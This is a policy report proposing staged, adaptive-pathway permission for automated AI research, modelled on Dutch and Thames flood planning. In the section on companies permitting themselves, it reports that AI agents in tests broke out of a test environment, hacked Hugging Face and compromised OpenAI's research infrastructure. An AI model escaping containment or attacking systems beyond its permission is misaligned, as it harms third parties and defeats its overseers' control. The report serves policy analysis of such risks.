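# Permitting automated AI research by an adaptive pathway instead of a single decision

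## What would be permitted, and who decides today

Automated AI research is AI research and development done by AI systems with little or no human direction of individual tasks. By the end of 2026 the leading AI companies had partly automated their research and development. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, write most of the companies' code and do a growing share of the research. Whether anyone should permit the remaining steps, and on what terms, is an open policy question. Here, a permission means that a regulator, a government or a company board allows a defined kind of automated AI research on stated conditions.

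An authority can make a single decision to allow automated AI research, forbid it or license it once, or it can follow an adaptive pathway. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions in which people take, skip or replace each later action according to what they observe. Climate planners use this method for problems such as sea defences, where nobody knows how far the water will rise. On a pathway, the authority grants permission in stages, each with its own limits, safeguards and conditions for moving on or back.

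### How a research task passes to AI agents

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, including a programmer accepting a suggested line of code. In this report, automated AI research means only work in which people no longer direct the individual tasks.

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an April 2026 experiment in which a task crossed that line. Anthropic wanted to know whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was judged by how much it closed the gap between the score the weak supervisor gets on its own and the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents then took over the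 problem, proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another. They closed 97% of the gap, using 800 cumulative hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

Humans still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also had a numerical score that let them see immediately whether an idea had worked, which much research lacks. So although the experiment is good evidence that agents can run an investigation, it is weak evidence that they can decide which ones are worth running.

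OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets the boundary in about the same place. The company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

### The feedback loop

Automating AI research differs from automating accountancy, for example, because the results can be used to improve the systems doing the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Software improvements can feed back into research almost immediately, whereas better chips require factories and take years. The paper uses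 "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Several frictions push the other way. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more whoever designs it. Chan and colleagues put the first of these frictions into a simple model. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Then

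dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour adds and β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything then hangs on the ratio r = λ/β. Above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Below 1, progress fades.

The available historical estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress would be ten times today's after about 17 months. But the estimates are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for *r* in the three subfields of AI research behind them run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values at which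 the loop dies out. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they probably overstate the contribution of software.

Evidence on the partial automation of 2026 is also mixed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The two findings may be compatible, since METR's data ran to late October and covered work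 inside the company. Outsiders cannot easily check, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published with most of the evidence METR had found most informative redacted by Anthropic.

### Why one decision is hard to get right

Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. In automated AI research, they disagree on all three. At a CSET workshop in July 2025, experts reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. Because the participants held different assumptions about how AI research works, CSET concluded that new data might not settle the argument. Even people who agree that *r* matters still face the uncertainty shown by the intervals above.

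People also disagree about values. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he counts such deaths as a harm of delay. He wants slower progress but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responds that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

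Each version of the single decision depends on one side of these disputes being right. If a government forbids the research and *r* turns out to be 0.7, it will have given up better medicine and software to prevent an acceleration that would have faded on its own. If it allows the research and *r* is 1.4, within two years it may face systems that improve ten times as fast as the ones it had in mind. A one-time licence would allow the research with safeguards, but someone would have to write them for systems that nobody has yet built. The usual method is to choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability, but this fails when the parties dispute both the probabilities and how much each outcome matters.

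Some calls for a ban include a condition for ending it. One example is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but does not specify how to measure either.

A pathway requires the parties to agree only on what they will do at a given reading, even if they expect different readings. Something similar is already under discussion. Kaplan (2026) recounts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" tied to measurements of their models. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular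 milestone. This sets a condition for moving forward, but a full pathway would also specify the readings at which a company must move back.

CSET's finding is a problem for adaptive pathways too. If nobody can reliably detect an intelligence explosion in advance, waiting for a measurement before acting may take too long.

### Companies permit themselves

For now, the companies make this decision themselves. OpenAI states that its own people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and they used that power in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). On July 20, after discovering that agents had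 compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7 it restricted its Astra model further, citing its own safety framework. OpenAI chose these measures and decided when to relax them. In the week after August 7, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, and total research computing in those workloads hardly changed.

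In a less dramatic case of a company clearing itself, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated research as very low, on the ground that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company's autonomy tests had mostly stopped being informative because the models did too well on them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. They may well have been right, but a survey of so few employees is weak support for such an important decision.

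The federal government relies mostly on voluntary pledges from AI companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls a month later. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The government has occasionally imposed restrictions. Nolan describes how export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks and how officials forced OpenAI to stagger a release. These measures concerned access to models and did not set terms for automated research.

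### What the state laws require

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have gone further than the federal government. Their laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which stay confidential, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also calls for published frameworks and incident reports.

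Unlike the other two, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

None of the three laws requires a permit for automated research. The closest provision is a registration requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text that preceded the final act. It bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The same text requires a company to comply with its own published framework, so a pause rule in that framework would be legally binding. But the company writes the framework and can change it by publishing the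 new version and a justification within 30 days.

The reporting duties also cover harm more than speed. Under the Illinois text, an incident means, broadly, death, injury, a realised catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A company whose agents doubled the pace of its research would not have to report that as an incident. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that existing reporting rules in general either cover internal research uses inadequately or fail to specify which indicators companies must report.

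### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting the speed or extent of that work. They warned that automated research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

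The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, along with Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. One copy of the letter had 1,171 names, and the software developer and blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

The letter's signatories asked for the option to slow down. They did not ask for a pause or for any company to change what it was doing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some went further within weeks. On September 12 Amodei called for slowing down immediately, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace the same day.

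The letter's wording left much open, which presumably helped so many rivals to sign. The Institute for Progress called "pacing" vague and proposed an if-then version with thresholds. Anthropic had already said in June that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates, and the letter specified none of these.

Planners who use adaptive pathways have terms for the first two. For example, a hypothetical permission might hold only while human reviewers catch at least 90% of the dangerous actions that research agents attempt in tests.

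- A signpost is a quantity that people monitor because it shows whether the current stage is still adequate, here the share of dangerous actions caught.
- A trigger is the reading of a signpost at which someone must take a decision agreed in advance, say 95%.
- A failure threshold is the condition under which the current stage no longer meets its objective, here any share below 90%.
- Lead time is the time from the moment the signpost reaches the trigger until the response takes effect, say three weeks to install stricter controls.

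If the share falls by one point a week, the reading will be 92% when the controls arrive, and the permission will stay in force. If it falls by two points a week, the reading will be 89% by then, and the controls will be too late.

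## How climate planners build an adaptive pathway

The 95% trigger in the last example came early enough when performance fell slowly but too late when it fell fast. Climate planners have the same difficulty with rising water, and they have a method for deciding where to set a trigger. They first have to decide what they are protecting, work out when each measure will stop protecting it, and list the measures that could replace it.

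### From army plans to flood plans

Parts of the method are older than climate planning. In the 1980s the US Army was trying to plan its doctrine 30 years ahead by extending current trends, which are a poor guide to such an uncertain future. RAND, an American research institute, developed an alternative, which *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out in five steps. Planners list the important assumptions in an existing plan, then identify which could fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts to watch, actions that make the assumption more likely to hold, and actions that prepare for its failure. The technique became useful to many more planners when the Cold War ended and even the near future became hard to predict.

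Dewar, in a later book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the steps using the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost. Phoning ahead for a table is a "shaping action" because it makes an assumption more secure. Asking a neighbour to lend a car in case one's own breaks down is a "hedging action".

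Good signposts are harder to find outside the restaurant business. RAND's work for the Army considered a future in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. Dewar and colleagues thought that one UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and that even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. They wanted signposts that were unambiguous and hard to fake, but admitted that planners cannot always have them. The oil company Shell found better signposts when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform would be profitable only if Soviet reform did not open Europe to cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners named people who might lead such a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

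Planners can see from a signpost of this kind that a plan is in trouble, but they still have to work out what to do. In 2001 Walker, Rahman and Cave proposed adaptive policymaking, in which planners choose their responses in advance. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) summarises how it works. Planners write a basic plan, set its signposts and triggers, and prepare responses to use only when a signpost reaches its trigger. A response may protect the plan without changing it, correct it, or take advantage of favourable developments. If the analysis behind the plan no longer holds, planners start again.

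Adaptive policymaking still produces one basic plan with precautions attached. Haasnoot and colleagues point out that it gives planners little help in deciding the order of actions, or whether to guard against a danger now or wait and watch for it. That guidance came from Dutch water management.

### Why failure is a condition and not a date

A new generation of climate scenarios had forced Dutch planners to change regulations and update existing adaptation plans, and more scenarios were sure to follow. According to *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024), the planners wanted a way of planning that depended less on any particular set of scenarios.

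In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) took the strategies already in use for flood defence, drinking water and the protection of Rotterdam's harbour, and examined how much climate change each could withstand. They called this limit an adaptation tipping point, which is another name for a failure threshold. They then used climate scenarios to estimate when each limit might be reached. Studies usually start with a climate scenario instead and work forward to the flood and the damage.

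For example, suppose a sea wall stops meeting its safety standard once the sea has risen 1.0 m. If the sea rises 10 mm a year from today, the wall will last 100 years. At 5 mm a year, it will last 200. A new climate projection can therefore move the date by a century, but the limit is still 1.0 m. Officials who disagree about the projection can agree on that limit, because it depends mostly on engineering. They can also measure sea level to see how much of the metre is left. If the plan gave only a replacement date, such as 2100, they would have nothing to check until it was too late to matter.

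Dates are still useful for budgeting and for deciding what is urgent, but they need only be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it adequate to estimate that a tipping point will be reached within 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a 2013 method, combines adaptive policymaking with work on tipping points. It takes signposts, triggers and prepared responses from adaptive policymaking, and uses tipping points to identify where in the plan one measure will stop working and another must replace it.

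### From an objective to a map

To illustrate the method, Haasnoot and colleagues applied it to a heavily simplified case of the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods.

The planners first set an objective for the next 100 years: no floods, a water shortage no more than once in ten years, and no harm to nature. They then tested the present system against scenarios in which, by 2100, the sea rises between 35 and 85 cm and the Dutch population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or grows to 24 million. The existing plan looked sufficient for about 30 years.

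Next they listed measures that could follow it and estimated a "sell-by date" for each, when it would reach its own failure threshold. Six of their ten measures for fresh water are below, with relative costs on a scale from 0 to +++.

| Measure | Sell-by date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the existing system with flexible lake levels | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake to +0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
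| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake to +0.6 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | 2070–2090 | + |
| Raise the lake to +1.1 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | after 2100 | ++ |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | ++ |

The dates rest on expert judgement, earlier modelling and an assumption that climate and society change in a straight line. New model results changed them almost at once, showing that the existing plan might last about 50 years if the country really would accept a shortage once in ten years. The original dates had matched a much stricter standard of one shortage in a century. The different target shifted the failure threshold by two decades without any change in the climate, which is why planners have to set the objective first and include a number in it. Haasnoot and colleagues note that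 policymakers sometimes prefer to keep targets vague, but planners can't calculate a threshold from a vague target.

A government can also respond to a threshold by changing the objective. The *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a series on adaptation, say planners often overlook this option. For the IJsselmeer, it would mean accepting more frequent shortages. That may be sensible, but it is also an easy way to make a failing measure look adequate.

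Once planners have the measures and dates, they can draw the pathway map, which usually looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line running from left to right through time, or along a changing condition such as sea level. The line ends at a terminal where the measure reaches its failure threshold. Interchange stations show which other measures planners could switch to. Any unbroken route from the left edge to the right is a pathway, and every pathway on the map meets the objective.

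Haasnoot and colleagues explain the idea with a hypothetical map that shows how long each policy would keep meeting its targets. Current policy starts to miss them after four years. Measures A and D would each then last the rest of the century. Measure B would last only about five years before planners had to switch again. Measure C would last the century in every scenario except one, so planners who chose it would risk having to switch again if that scenario occurred.

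Planners leave out routes that make no sense, such as starting with the largest measure, which may turn out to be unnecessary and can be built later. They also mark the choices that close off others. If the Dutch government deals with floods by installing much bigger pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it can no longer store extra water by raising the lake. Planners call this loss of later options lock-in, and they can see it on the map before the government commits to the pumps.

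Planners list the costs and side effects of each remaining route on a scorecard. Raising the lake's level, for instance, would deepen shallow water that many species need. People weigh these effects differently, so the scorecard does not rank the routes. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore drew preferred routes for three political outlooks. People who trust government to control water would adjust the lake's level. Those who put nature and equity first would cut demand by changing crops or moving farms. People who believe in markets would rely on more efficient technology and hardier crops.

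These routes separate later, but all three groups could accept more efficient regional water use as a first step without settling their argument about the role of government. For a dispute about values, this is probably the method's most attractive feature. However, the argument returns at the first station where the routes divide.

The first actions in a plan include cheap steps that keep later ones possible. The Dutch would not need to raise the lake's water level substantially before 2080, but doing so will become very expensive if people fill the shore with ordinary houses in the meantime. So the illustrative plan includes building rules for land outside the dikes. Engineers who replace an old sluice would build the new one to cope with other water levels, and the government could pay for research into hardier crops. These measures cost money now and may never be used, but they provide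 option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Where the trigger goes

A new sea wall is no use if work on it starts on the day the old one fails. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt*, reason backwards from the failure threshold by the lead time, which covers study and preparation as well as construction. This gives the latest moment at which planners can choose the next measure and still have it working in time. If change is steady, the reasoning comes down to a subtraction:

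trigger = failure threshold − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose the wall that fails at 1.0 m of sea-level rise takes 30 years to replace. At 10 mm a year, the sea will rise 0.30 m in that time, so the trigger is 0.70 m. At 5 mm a year, it will rise 0.15 m, so the trigger is 0.85 m.

The two possible mistakes have different consequences. Suppose planners expect 5 mm a year and set the trigger at 0.85 m, but the sea rises at 10 mm. It will reach 1.0 m after 15 years, with the new wall half finished. People behind the old wall will then live below the safety standard for another 15 years, and the sea will stand at 1.15 m when the replacement is ready. Now suppose the planners expect 10 mm, set the trigger at 0.70 m, and get 5 mm. The new wall will be ready when the sea is at 0.85 m, 30 years before anyone needs it. That wastes money, but nobody floods. Planners who consider the flood much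 worse than the waste should use the fastest plausible rate, and recalculate as measurements come in. (If the rate itself keeps rising, the subtraction gives a trigger that is too late, and a later section takes up that case.)

Lead time depends on the replacement, so one failure threshold can have several triggers. If engineers could raise the existing wall in ten years instead of building a new one, the trigger for that work would be 0.90 m at 10 mm a year. An authority that does nothing at 0.70 m has therefore lost the chance to have a new wall in time, whether or not it meant to. Haasnoot and colleagues add that earlier choices can shorten the lead time, because some measures build on work already done while others require clearing away the old structure.

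The example so far assumes that planners know the exact sea level, but real measurements vary from year to year. If planners need five years of data to be confident that the sea has passed a given level, they should add those five years to the lead time. In the 10 mm case, this lowers the trigger from 0.70 m to 0.65 m.

The delay before planners detect a trend depends heavily on what they measure. In a 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues examined when a standard statistical test would first pick up a trend in simulated Dutch weather, under a scenario with 4 °C of warming by 2100. For the summer rainfall deficit, half the simulations gave a signal between about 2025 and 2035. For average summer river flow, the signal came between about 2035 and 2045, so planners who watched the river would have learned of the same warming about ten years later.

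Floods and flood damage are even slower to show a change, because extreme events are rare. But these are what officials and voters care about, and a trend in average river flow may not persuade anyone to spend money on a dike. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend watching both measurements close to the cause, such as global sea level, and measurements of how well the system is performing, such as flood damage. The first kind tends to change earlier, and the second is more persuasive to the people who have to act.

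They also suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. They would treat a trend as a strong signal if it would appear by chance less than 5% of the time, and as a weak one if it would appear by chance up to 25% of the time. A weak signal may be enough to start a study or reserve some land, while large investments usually need a strong one. But if a project has a lead time of 20 or 30 years and a serious penalty for being late, it can be right to act on weak evidence, because waiting for certainty in effect means choosing a later trigger.

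### What has to be true for the method to work

The method depends on several conditions, and planners who follow every step above can still fail if their problem doesn't meet them. Water managers can usually assume that most of these conditions hold.

- Change has to be slow compared with the response. A 30-year building project is tolerable only because the sea takes decades to use up the margin. The simple trigger rule also needs a rate that stays roughly steady over the lead time.
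- People have to be able to see the change before it does its damage. Sea level, land use and population mostly move gradually. Peak river flows vary so much that a trend can stay hidden for a long time, and an abrupt change may give no signal at all.
- The readings have to be honest. Dewar and colleagues worried about this because a military opponent may send false messages. The sea does not, although the people who report on it might.
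- Planners have to know roughly where each measure fails. For a dike they have engineering models and long experience. Without such knowledge they have nothing to subtract the lead time from.
- Later measures have to remain available. Planners postpone the largest ones because they expect to be able to add them when necessary. If delay makes a measure impossible, leaving it until later is a mistake.
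- Somebody has to be in charge when the trigger arrives, with the money and legal power to act. That may be decades and several governments after the plan was written. The Dutch programme has a standing group of ten experts to watch for signals, but other people must take the decisions.
- A late response has to be survivable. If a replacement for the IJsselmeer measures comes five years late, farmers go short of water for five years and then the system recovers. Where the lead time is long and the harm from lateness is very large, Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal can be too risky, and that the authority should decide in advance.

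## What adaptive climate plans have achieved

Planners can meet all of these conditions on paper without changing anything on the riverbank. Supporters of adaptive pathways might be claiming that the method produces better plans, that monitoring leads authorities to correct their dates, or, more demandingly, that authorities make a costly change of course when a signpost reaches its trigger. A staged permission for automated AI research would depend heavily on the third claim, because somebody would have to restrict profitable work when a signpost reached its trigger. The climate record moderately supports the first claim. It also includes one authority that has revised its dates in earnest, but almost no evidence yet of costly switches.

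### Better plans, mostly on paper

For their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues collected 1,442 papers that cite one of three founding works on adaptive pathways and studied 238 of them closely. Of these, 167 contained a case study, and 68 of the case studies involved stakeholders. Eighteen papers named indicators to monitor. Only 13 set values that would trigger an action, and most of those used the values to generate pathways in a computer model. The typical study in this field therefore lays out possible pathways without specifying when to switch between them.

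Drawing the map seems to help. In workshops for the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, participants discovered that they had unknowingly favoured wider riverbeds or higher levees. They concluded that they had more options than they had imagined, and that ignoring some could lead to lock-in. On the Eyre Peninsula in South Australia, officials and residents were relieved to learn that they could stagger their investments.

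Planning exercises can also backfire. In one, officials came to better understand how uncertain future sea levels are, but then used that uncertainty to justify a fixed solution. They had no experience of adaptive plans, thought the law might not allow such plans, and did not want to prescribe future actions that might be hard to enforce.

Much of the evidence that pathways improve planning comes from participants' feedback and the reviewers' own experience. Haasnoot also led the 2013 paper that introduced the method. The evidence would be more convincing if someone had compared authorities that used pathways with similar ones that planned in the usual way.

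In their review, Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that authorities have fully implemented few pathways worldwide. They do not say how many authorities have switched from one pathway to another. They also cite an assessment of 61 coastal regions that found some evidence of pathways-like studies in eight, mostly in rich countries.

### What London watches

London has one of the longest records of adaptive climate planning. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. According to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's monitoring report for the plan's ten-year review, 330 km of walls, embankments, gates and barriers along the estuary protect 1.42 million people and more than £321 billion of property.

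The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich. On most high tides the gates stay open and the walls upstream hold the water. When the agency forecasts a tide that would come over the walls, it closes the gates. As the sea rises, the gates will have to close more often. Frequent closures leave engineers less time for maintenance, obstruct shipping and make the barrier more likely to fail when it is needed. The agency therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, which serves as a failure threshold. It can postpone reaching the limit by raising the upstream walls so that they hold back higher tides with the gates open.

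The agency tracks ten indicators, divided into 27 more detailed ones. They include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier closures, the number of people at risk and public attitudes to flooding. It checks them every five years and rewrites the plan's recommendations every ten. It has roughly kept to this timetable. It published the first five-year review in 2016 and the full update, promised for 2022, in April 2023. The plan's home page, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), shows that a summary of the 15-year monitoring review followed in August 2026.

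The closure limit was tested early. The agency closed the barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, which included an exceptionally wet and stormy winter. It told Carbon Brief that the figure in its strategy was an average over time, so one such year did not make the risk of failure unacceptable. This was reasonable, since up to 2020 only eight years had more than five closures and only three had more than ten. But the episode also shows how easily an authority can explain away a bad reading. If a trigger is an average, the plan should state in advance how many years it covers.

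Another indicator did fall below its target. The agency wants at least 98% of the estuary's fixed defences to meet their required condition. The share fell from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5% at the ten-year review, and some defences had slipped to a lower grade. The agency suspected that ageing and climate change were wearing out the defences faster than it had assumed in its maintenance programme. It gave priority to repairing the substandard defences that it maintains itself, and began work on a broader strategy to address the decline. The monitoring worked as intended here, although repairs are cheap compared with the other measures on the London map.

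### Which dates moved, and why

The ten-year review also moved two of the plan's main dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out.

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
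| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The monitoring report proposed changing the dates by which the defences must reach their required heights, but not the heights themselves, which is how the method is meant to work.

Measurements did not clearly show that the sea had risen faster than planned. The Environment Agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), put the rise at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, at about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014. That was slightly above the plan's projection, and the agency thought a much faster rise unlikely. Five years later it reported an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.4 mm for the whole period since 1911. The rise had clearly accelerated, but the current rate matched both the original plan's projections and the highest scenario in the new national projections of 2018, in which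 the sea at Southend rises 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. The tide gauge measurements could not yet be used to tell which projection London was following.

In 2021 the agency said it might have to raise the upstream walls earlier because it had decided to plan for the highest of the new scenarios and had adopted a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides, which it uses to predict closures. So new projections, a corrected baseline and a more cautious choice of scenario did more to move the date than any signpost reaching a trigger. Downstream, a corrected estimate put the level of an extreme storm tide lower than the 2012 plan had assumed, which by itself might have allowed a later deadline. The agency kept the 2040 deadline and increased the time it allows for planning the downstream works from five years to between 10 and 15.

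The agency moved the date of the barrier decision because the old plan left 20 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, and the agency judged that planning and approval needed more. It also reopened the choice of option. In 2012 it had favoured either upgrading the present barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. Its economic review then found that all the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so flood storage and a barrier near Tilbury are still possible.

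The London plan is therefore good evidence that an authority with a fixed review cycle will revise its dates, even when the change is inconvenient. Without a required review, the plan might still include the 2065 date. But this is only one plan, run by a national agency with decades of tide records, and changing a date in a document is easy.

### The bill for a new barrier

The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They said it was closing more often than anticipated. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

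If a new barrier takes 30 years to complete, the government must decide by 2030 for London to have it by 2060, and needed to decide by 2020 for London to have it by 2050. The published plan allows until 2040, so a 30-year project begun then would finish in 2070, between 10 and 20 years late. Thirty years is the upper estimate, and the agency has said publicly only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier. Even so, the plan's date for its most expensive decision may already be wrong, three years after the plan's first full review.

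The number of closures would have given little warning. In 2021 the agency could find no statistically significant increase in annual closures. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* counts 75 in the 2000s and 74 in the 2010s, but the Financial Times reported that the agency expected 50 a year by 2035. Closures are a late signal, like flood damage in the Dutch case. The agency had expected this pattern, predicting that closures would accelerate along with sea level rise.

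The plan is to relieve the barrier mainly by raising the walls upstream. But Today in the Markets reports that a review for the mayor of London found only 9 km of the 126 km of defences west of the barrier high enough to last beyond 2050. Across the estuary, the agency is responsible for only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length, and other organisations and landowners are responsible for the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency carry out neglected maintenance and charge the owner, but further out it has no express power to force owners to do the work. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, describes doubts inside the agency about whether the upstream plans are feasible, given how many landowners it would have to persuade.

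Funding is no more certain. Rosanes notes that £20 billion is more than double earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion for a replacement barrier. The agency's published estimate for all the estuary's flood defence work to 2100 was £16.2 billion, which was itself 50% more than in 2012. After the ten-year review, the plan's advisory group wrote to the environment secretary asking for long-term funding and for the plan to have a legal footing in the planning system (summarised in UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*). The Environment Agency promised an investment strategy by 2025 that would propose how to pay for a new barrier. According to Rosanes, nobody had found a way to fund the £20 billion by August 2026.

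The physical work done under the plan so far is more modest. The Institution of Civil Engineers puts the cost of the estuary's asset management programme, which began in 2015, at £450 million (ICE's *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)*). The agency and its partners have also created new habitat to compensate for 58 hectares that they expect to lose to rising water by 2025. Large-scale raising of the walls will not start until 2035, and the 2023 update kept London on its original pathway. London has not yet made a costly switch because the plan has not required one.

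The first step that will clearly hurt somebody comes in 2035, when the agency will have to withdraw flood protection from some people in west London for the sake of a larger number who might need it later. At present the agency also closes the barrier when the river is high, to protect parts of west London from river floods. It plans to phase this out by 2035 to save closures for the tides. Ivan Haigh, a coastal scientist quoted in *Before the flood*, warns that the barrier will reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if closures for river floods continue. Modelling for the Environment Agency's *West London Communities project* shows that people in Richmond, Twickenham, Teddington and Kingston will face higher water when these closures stop. The agency set up the project to find other ways of managing their risk.

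### Who pays and who decides

The Dutch have gone furthest in answering the questions that London has left open. The Delta Programme has long-term funding and a legal basis, and its managers plan to evaluate the adaptive plan every six years while the expert group watches for signals. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, the indicators used in the Netherlands, London and New York cover climate, population and land use, the effects of floods and droughts, and changes in people's values. A future Dutch government could still ignore a signal, but it would have fewer excuses because the review is scheduled and the programme already has a budget.

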